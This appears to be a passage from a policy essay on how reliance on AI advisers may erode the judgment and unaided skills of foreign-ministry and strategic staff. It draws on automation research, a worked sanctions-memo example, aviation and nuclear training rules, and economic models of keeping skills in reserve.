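Losing one kind of skill might make room for another. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) is mainly about commanders who use systems that nobody can fully explain. Wood and Rebera treat judgment as a resource that runs down with use and recovers with rest. They argue that, by default, commanders should not use such systems, and should hand over a task only if their judgment would otherwise run out before the important decisions were over.

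Wood and Rebera imagine a meter that runs from 100 to 0. Commanders who delegate tasks should finish the day close to 0, and if they finish at 40 they have delegated too much. Wood and Rebera suggest that, with this discipline, the loss of technical skills may turn into "re-skilling" in human ones such as self-knowledge and judgment, an idea they take from Vallor.

Few offices work like this. Strategic staff use AI mostly to save time on ordinary days, and the Pentagon's leaders encourage them to use it as widely as possible. The rule would also be risky for a foreign ministry, because a desk officer who finished every afternoon near 0 would have nothing left if fighting started that evening. Wood and Rebera admit that they have no sure remedy if people always hand over the same task first. Strategic staff would probably hand over reading and summarising first, and that is how they learn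 the file.

Wood and Rebera also compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who notices small signs of what the animal is about to do. Berlin used almost the same comparison for political judgment, but his Bismarck knew the Germans, the French and the Russians, whereas Wood and Rebera's operator knows the machine. An official might become very good at sensing when a question was beyond an AI adviser's abilities, and still know less about the rival state every year. That skill would be useful for monitoring the AI, but it would not replace the lost skill of understanding the rival.

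### Do aims come before the analysis?

Almost everyone in this debate wants people to decide what outcomes are worth, but they disagree about when people work that out. Officials who know their aims before the analysis starts can give it to a machine and keep their judgment intact. But if they form their aims while doing the analysis, handing it over also takes away part of their judgment.

Goldfarb and Lindsay recommend that, where nobody can specify judgment in advance, a person should see the machine's prediction and then decide. This assumes that the person can judge well without having worked on the problem. Their economic argument that prediction and judgment are complements gives no reason to believe that. Renic and Vallor assume roughly the opposite, that people develop the sense they need for such decisions only by struggling with them themselves.

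Both assumptions are too strong. Officials don't need to read forty reports to know that they want to avoid a nuclear war. But they seldom know beforehand how much economic pain they would accept for a slightly better chance of peace, because they have never had to choose. Equally, ministers have always based decisions on papers that other people wrote, and they still have aims. They work out those aims partly by questioning their staff and hearing objections, which only helps if some of the people in the room have worked through the material and have views of their own.

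### A sanctions memo with three options

Suppose a state is sending drone parts to a country at war, and a minister asks for advice on sanctions. An AI adviser produces a list of options and recommends the second.

| Option | Chance that shipments stop within a year | Chance of serious retaliation | Cost to own economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the assets of twelve officials | 15% | 5% | £0.05 billion |
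| Ban exports of machine tools | 35% | 20% | £0.4 billion |
| Ban imports of the state's oil | 50% | 45% | £3 billion |

Even if every number is correct, the table contains several value judgments. Its measure of success is stopping the shipments, although governments also impose sanctions to punish, to reassure an ally or to show that a rule matters. The asset freeze might be the best option for reassuring an ally. The one-year limit counts against measures that work slowly. The cost column covers only the government's own economy, so it omits job losses in the other state. Somebody also had to decide what counts as "serious" retaliation, including whether arresting two tourists would qualify.

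The list of options also reflects choices. It leaves out doing nothing and offering the other state something in return for stopping. It puts the recommended option between a weak one and a drastic one, which makes that option look moderate.

The recommendation also implies a range for what stopping the shipments is worth to the government. Let S be that value and R the harm that serious retaliation would do, both in billions of pounds. The machine-tool ban is then worth 0.35S − 0.20R − 0.4, and the other two options have similar formulas. If R is 4, the machine-tool ban is better than the asset freeze only if S is more than 4.75, and better than the oil ban only if S is less than 24. Accepting the recommendation on these terms therefore means valuing an end to the shipments at between £4.75 billion and £24 billion. If stopping them is worth less than about £1.7 billion, the best course is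 to do nothing, which isn't one of the listed options.

Now suppose the machine-tool ban would also do £2 billion of harm to ordinary people in the other state, and the minister thinks this should count in full. The ban then beats the asset freeze only if S is more than 14.75, even though the forecasts are the same as before.

An article in War on the Rocks points out that the military can use algorithms to make decisions quickly only if every component of the decision can be expressed in numbers. To meet that requirement, someone would have to write down S. A language model can recommend the machine-tool ban without anyone writing down S, so the minister may never learn that the recommendation involved a trade-off.

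Goldfarb and Lindsay could reasonably cite this memo as support for their view. A person would have had to supply the values anyway, and with AI an official can recalculate the table for a different S within minutes, ask who would be hurt, and request ten more options. Nobody had time for that when the desk spent the whole week drafting three options. Human drafters also hide values in lists, as when a staff officer who wants a particular result puts it between two bad alternatives.

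The critics could reply that the official has to know what to ask. Suppose an official had spent that week reading about the machine-tool trade and discovered that the other state's trade ministry privately wanted the shipments to stop, but that the ministry's influence depended on the firms the ban would ruin. The official might then conclude that stopping the shipments this year was the wrong aim, and that keeping the ministry influential mattered more. The official could not reach that conclusion by changing S in the formula.

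A good AI adviser might find the same fact and even propose the new aim. The official would then have to judge an aim they had not worked out themselves. Ministers often do this, but it is harder for someone who knows the trade ministry only from the memo.

The memo's other hidden choices are easier to find. A trained official who has never worked on the file can ask who pays, what the deadline excludes and whether doing nothing is an option. AI probably leaves more time for these questions, but it leaves less room for the judgments officials reach when something they read while writing the paper changes their minds about its purpose.

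### Evidence that would help

An experiment could test whether officials can judge aims well without doing the analysis themselves. Researchers would give two groups of officials the same reporting and the same amount of time. One group would draft the options, while the other would receive an AI memo and spend the time examining it. Each official would then state what the government should be trying to achieve, who would be worse off and which options were missing. Judges who didn't know which group each official belonged to would score the answers.

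If the group with the AI memo noticed as many value choices as the other group, Goldfarb and Lindsay would have the better case, at least for officials who had already learned the job. If that group mostly accepted the memo's aim, the result would favour Vallor and Renic. To detect withering rather than the influence of one memo, the researchers would have to retest the same people after a year or more of working with AI, and include beginners. The judges could score whether an official noticed the foreign workers, but not how much those workers should count. Records of how offices used the time they saved would also help.

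No experiment appears to have tested whether AI support leaves more or less room for political judgment. Goldfarb and Lindsay reason from economics and military history, Renic from past wars, and Wood and Rebera from philosophy. Lushenko's survey of senior officers measured how much they trusted AI, not how it affected their judgment. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) proposes ways to measure whether a system supports sound reasoning under uncertainty and improves decisions through feedback. These measures could form part of a test.

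Margondai and colleagues report that experiments favour moving people from producing work to specifying and checking it, but that labour-market data barely show such a move yet. In a small, disputed essay experiment they describe, the people who wrote with a language model reported the least ownership of their essays. If officials feel the same about a sanctions memo, they may defend its aim less firmly when a minister questions it, or mind less when the minister quietly changes it.

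## Keeping staff able to work without AI, and whether it is worth the cost

Officials who hand their work to AI will stay able to do it themselves only if their agency finds them another way to practice. Bainbridge spent much of her 1983 paper on remedies for the same problem among plant operators, and most of them have a fairly obvious counterpart in a ministry. But they all use up some of the time that AI saves, and there is little evidence of how well any of them works for strategic staff.

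### Bainbridge's remedies in a ministry

The most direct remedy is to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift. Bainbridge expected some managers to laugh at this, and said that they would then have to provide practice on a simulator.

The office equivalent of hand control is a period without AI. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) lists some rules that institutions already use, including AI-free settings and a minimum number of cases that people must handle alone before they get access to AI. A desk officer could write one country update in ten from the raw reports. That would give up a tenth of the time that AI saves on updates, however fast the AI is. The harder part is finding the time in busy weeks, such as when the minister wants three papers by Thursday.

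Some workers want the practice. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Operators who keep their skill know they can cope if the automatic system fails. Some analysts probably want to write their own assessments for the same reason.

Bainbridge thought that a very primitive simulator could teach how a process behaves, and that only teaching fast, accurate reactions required a close copy of the plant. A crisis exercise can therefore be useful even if its imaginary rival is unconvincing. If the organisers switch off the AI halfway through, staff will find out whether they can still locate the original reports, reach the right people and agree on a position.

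Analysts need some practice with situations that unfold over days. Bainbridge noted that operators can learn to recognise some faults from still pictures of a control panel, but need a moving simulator for faults that show up as changes over time. Similarly, a mobilisation may be visible only as a gradual change in routine reporting, so a folder of documents from one day would be poor training. It would be better to give analysts the reports from an old crisis a day at a time, with the names changed, and have them write an assessment every evening.

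Training cannot simulate faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies and having trainees solve problems using only the information they have. Written procedures cannot cover every case, so operators have to fill the gaps. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends this criticism to training in general. Training can extend people's abilities or limit them to what the system requires. The second kind treats differences in how people work as a defect, although systems often keep running only because people adapt to conditions the designers didn't foresee. Many governments now run courses in AI literacy, which teach staff how the models work and where they fail. These courses may help officials monitor the models,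 but they don't teach the subjects officials work on, such as a border dispute.

Training also has to cover the system that staff may have to take over from. Hollnagel and Dekker cite the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training, and nobody had told the pilots about the software that pushed the nose down. Similarly, the police chief didn't know that his force had used Copilot.

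Bainbridge also wanted systems to fail obviously and to reason in ways that operators could follow. Language models do both badly. An easier safeguard from the same paper is to show the most important readings on displays wired directly to the plant, and use the computer's displays only for detail. For a ministry, this would mean keeping a way to read the original cables and telephone the embassy without going through the AI. This would help when the AI is down or when staff suspect that somebody has tampered with it.

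### Aviation's return to manual practice

Aviation has tried the first remedy on a large scale. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) recounts that in January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration, citing an increase in handling errors, encouraged airlines to include manual flying in ordinary flights and training. A joint working group of government and industry recommended the same later that year. In 2016 government auditors found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient at manual flying, and could not easily determine how often they flew manually. The agency therefore couldn't tell whether its advice had had any effect.

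Binding rules are easier to check, but they may require the wrong kind of practice. A US airline pilot must have made three take-offs and three landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. The older copilot on Air France 447 had just met a recent-experience requirement, but was no better prepared for the emergency as a result.

The rules for US nuclear operators are stricter. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every quarter, about 11% of full-time hours. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also practise specified emergencies and take an operating test every year. Because the plant is automated, the shift quota mainly prevents long absences, and the exercises and test do more to keep operators in practice.

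An agency that copied only the quota of seven days a quarter without AI would still need the test to find out whether its analysts could do the work unaided.

### Thinking before asking

Canter's rule that officers should frame a problem before they turn to AI lets them practice during ordinary work. Shell has a similar rule for early-career employees, according to a Boston Consulting Group report that Singh and colleagues cite.

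The evidence for such rules is indirect. Gan and Gan cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which concludes that "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make people think before they accept a machine's advice, can reduce overreliance on AI. But people who rely less on a machine while they have it may still be unable to work without it a year later. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani and others (2025) in which high-school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more mathematics problems while they had it. When the researchers took the tutor away, those students scored lower than classmates who had never had one. A think-first rule should prevent this kind of loss, but the experiment doesn't show that it would. The programmers and puzzle solvers who thought for themselves before using AI did learn more, but they had chosen to work that way.

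The think-first rule is also easy to evade. An official with an hour left can ask the AI to frame the problem and then reword its answer. Hollnagel and Dekker distinguish between work as managers imagine it and work as people do it, and the rule could easily be followed only in the work managers imagine.

An agency could make evasion less tempting by asking officials for very little. Before opening the AI's paper, the official would write half a page giving a view, a probability where one makes sense, and the fact most likely to change that view. In the island case, an official who had written 40% before seeing the AI's 20% would have to explain the difference, and would know which reports had led to the higher figure. Singh and colleagues cite work by de Véricourt and Gürkan showing that people who supervise a machine may never learn whether its judgment is better than theirs, because of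 the way they verify its output. Recording the official's estimate before they see the AI's, and keeping both, avoids that problem when events later settle the question.

AI can also criticise analysts' work. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, runs a programme called REASON that is developing AI to point out overlooked evidence and weak reasoning in analysts' draft reports. The analyst still reads the material and writes the paper, and may get more criticism than a busy supervisor would offer. But this criticism addresses the argument and can't show whether the forecast was right.

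### Offices whose job is to disagree

Some governments already have staff whose job is to challenge official assessments, mostly for reasons that predate AI. After the Chilcot inquiry criticised Britain's case for invading Iraq, the Ministry of Defence in 2018 published a handbook, *The Good Operation*, which warned against groupthink and explained how to make a "reasonable challenge". In 2022 the ministry set up an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, which commissions outside work and runs war games and red teams (groups that argue against a plan or play the enemy). It also worked with the Foreign Office on a training pack about challenge. Britain's forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, has put strategic questions to about 1,300 civil servants, including whether China would invade Taiwan.

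Red teams give some people regular practice in working out an independent view. There seem to be no published measurements of whether their members, or the analysts they challenge, become better at it. Most staff get none of this practice because red teams are small. A red team that begins by asking the same AI as the analysts for counterarguments isn't very independent.

A second opinion can also be worse than the first. In 1976 the US government asked a group of outside experts, Team B, to question the CIA's view of Soviet military power, and the CIA eventually revised its estimates. Later evidence suggested that Team B had exaggerated Soviet strength. Before the Iraq war, a Pentagon office produced alternative intelligence on links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Douglas Feith, who headed the office, defended its work as healthy criticism of the CIA's intelligence. Senator Carl Levin said it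 had manipulated intelligence to support the policy the administration preferred. A minister who dislikes an AI adviser's estimate could likewise use a challenge office to get one that supports the policy they prefer.

*Ironies of Public Service Automation* (Lindgren, 2023) revisits Bainbridge's argument for public services. Lindgren's *Från blankett till robot* reports on a project about Swedish municipalities, where people hope that automating administrative work will cut costs. Much municipal casework follows rules, so a supervisor can compare a clerk's decision with the correct one, which a policy planner's supervisor usually can't do.

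### When an employer pays for skill it rarely uses

Two economic models from 2026 are about how much skill an organisation should preserve. Singh and colleagues imagine an employer whose AI does a job better than the workers do but sometimes fails, leaving them to do it alone. The employer chooses how much of the work to involve the workers in. Involving them more lowers output now but improves their skill later, and involving them too little lets their skill decline.

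In the model, the share of work that keeps a worker's skill constant is γ/(φπ + γ), where γ is how fast unused skill erodes, φ is how fast people learn by doing, and π is the chance that the AI fails. One of the paper's illustrations sets γ at 0.3 and φ at 0.5. At those values, a worker must be involved in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 92% if it fails 5% of the time. This is a version of Bainbridge's irony that the most reliable systems may need the most training. The result depends on the assumption that workers learn best from an AI that usually works but sometimes doesn't.

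The employer has less reason to pay for practice as the AI becomes more reliable, because it needs the workers less often. With the other values in the same illustration, it pays for practice only if it expects the AI to fail more than about 10% of the time. When it does pay, it involves the least skilled workers most, because improving their skill costs least.

That 10% threshold would be a poor guide for a ministry, because the model gives every task the same value. If the work that came back to staff mattered twenty times as much as ordinary work, the threshold would fall to about 0.5%. Few people would accept a 10% failure rate in advice on a possible war, so a ministry that accepts the model should preserve some staff skill even when its AI is very good, beginning with junior staff.

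The result changes when workers can move between two employers that pay the same. Workers prefer the job that teaches them more, so each employer has a reason to train people, but mainly those whose skill is already close to the AI's. An employer can also gain by leaving the training to its rival, because skilled workers can later move. In one example, the employer that trained nobody earned 7.73 per worker and the one that trained everybody earned 7.47.

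A foreign ministry with fixed pay scales might attract good analysts by letting them think for themselves, and then lose them to a contractor. But if they move to the defence ministry, the state still has their skill. A single department will undervalue that benefit to the rest of the state, which is a good argument for paying centrally to train analysts to work without AI.

The model is weakest on experienced staff. It assumes that anyone at least as good as the AI keeps their skill without practice, which is hard to reconcile with the decline in the airline pilots' navigation skills. It also assumes that everyone knows when the AI has failed.

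### How a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan model the work of checking instead of production. In their model, an organisation uses an automated checker and its own staff to catch a particular kind of error. Staff expertise fades without practice or training, and new training takes time to have an effect. The managers foresee all this and bear the full cost of every missed error, so they have no incentive to be careless. They choose whatever minimises the total cost of errors, practice and training.

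The model measures evidence in units that can be added. In its middle case, general knowledge contributes 0.25, staff expertise 2.46 and the checker 6.25, for a total of 8.96. If staff are allowed to wrongly flag 5% of sound work, the share of errors they catch is Φ(√total − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the checker, they catch 91% of errors. Without it, the total falls to 2.71 and they catch 50%.

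Gan and Gan then compare three organisations that differ only in how good their checker is after working for a long time without interruption.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

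These results come from a simulation, not measurements. They show that sensible managers could end up with staff who catch barely a fifth of the errors on the first day without the machine. Expertise adds less while a good checker is working, so managers have less reason to pay for it.

Over a long period, the organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors than the one with the weakest, 8.8% against 15.0%. During interruptions it misses more, 41.3% against 23.0%. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the ministry wants the fewest mistakes overall or a minimum standard on its worst days. In the model, guaranteeing that staff will always catch at least half the errors adds nothing to the organisation's costs with the two weaker checkers, and about 15% with the best one.

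A plan to retrain staff after the AI fails doesn't guarantee that they will have the expertise they need. If they lose 10% of their expertise each period, and new training first has an effect four periods after the failure, they must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 times, the expertise they need. If a period is three months and it takes two years to train a country analyst, the figure is about 2.1. Training already under way reduces it, as does any skill staff recover by working without the AI.

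A ministry could measure some of this by giving staff papers with planted errors, first with the AI's help and then without it. Some papers would have to be sound, or an official who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Gan and Gan calculate that even 100 flawed and 100 sound cases give only a rough estimate, so a single desk would be far too small, though an agency could combine results from many desks. The test would work for misread sources and faulty arithmetic, but not for estimates like the 20% chance of invasion.

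### Should ministries let the skill go?

People often give up skills without much harm. Few officials can take shorthand or use a table of logarithms, and nobody proposes regular practice in either. The airline pilots who had forgotten how to navigate by radio beacon almost never needed that skill. If AI becomes dependable enough, officials might not need to know how to write a country update without it either, and the hours spent practising would be better spent talking to foreign diplomats.

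An official who is out of practice may also be a worse backup than another AI. Suppose a ministry's main AI and a second one from another company are each unavailable 2% of the time, or about 175 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, both will be unavailable at once for about three and a half hours a year. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it has a good enough second checker, can delay the decision, or can get outside experts in time.

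Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, go further and argue that keeping people in the process can make it worse. In intense warfare, they expect decisions to arrive faster than anyone can consider them. They argue that officers under that pressure will approve recommendations in batches, defer to the machine or change its settings without permission, so that human control becomes an illusion. They quote an Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by the Lavender system and described having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

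The argument applies only partly to strategic staff, who usually have hours or days to complete a task. It does apply to an official who has to approve fifty AI summaries in a morning. The agency should either give that official fewer summaries or stop describing the approval as a check.

The argument for a second AI is strongest when failures are accidental and unrelated. If one in ten of the main system's failures also disables the backup, the ministry is without both for about 18 hours a year instead of three and a half. Two AI systems that read the same false reports may also agree on the same wrong answer, and a hostile state would have good reason to plant such reports. It would also want to act after a long quiet spell. In Gan and Gan's model, the organisation with the best checker misses 78.5% of errors when an interruption begins then, compared with an average of 8.8%. The US Navy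 stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars because satellites did it better, then brought the lessons back in the 2010s, partly because it feared an enemy would interfere with the satellites.

Dependence on suppliers is a weaker reason to keep human skill than it may seem, because a ministry can move to another supplier's model or run one on its own computers that no company can switch off. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, for example, it mostly moved to other models. Human skill matters most during the weeks or months of changeover, or if a foreign government bars all its companies from supplying the ministry.

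Accountability is a better reason to keep staff able to work without AI, although officials can be accountable for work they don't do themselves, just as ministers answer for aircraft they can't fly. Canter fears a future in which agencies learn to say that "the computer did it", and argues that accountability depends on more than who wrote the prompt. To answer for an assessment, somebody has to be able to explain why it is reasonable and what would show it to be wrong. That takes knowledge of the subject and practice in questioning assessments, but not the ability to draft them quickly.

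An analyst who thinks the AI's assessment is wrong can object, but a minister with a decision to make will probably want an alternative, and only someone who can still do the analysis can provide one. A ministry that can work without AI for a month, even slowly, can also turn down a supplier's new price or conditions, which it would probably have to accept if it couldn't manage for a week.

These arguments support keeping some skills and dropping others. Strategic staff can safely forget how to do work that an independent system can take over, or that can wait until somebody has relearned it, such as formatting, routing and most routine summaries about quiet places. They should keep the ability to read original reporting and reach a view on the few countries where a crisis could arrive within days, because learning one of these countries takes far longer than that. The ministry needs more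 than one person with this ability per country, since people leave and fall ill, but it doesn't need everyone to have it. It should rotate the work, because analysts who spent all their time without AI would produce less, and agencies that reward AI use would promote them last.

How much practice staff need to stay able to work without AI is unknown. Writing one paper in ten without it may be enough for an experienced analyst but far too little for someone who has never done the job that way. To find out, Gan and Gan propose giving teams a new tool in random order and periodically testing all of them without it. Many ministries will introduce AI one team at a time anyway, so choosing the order at random would take almost no extra effort.
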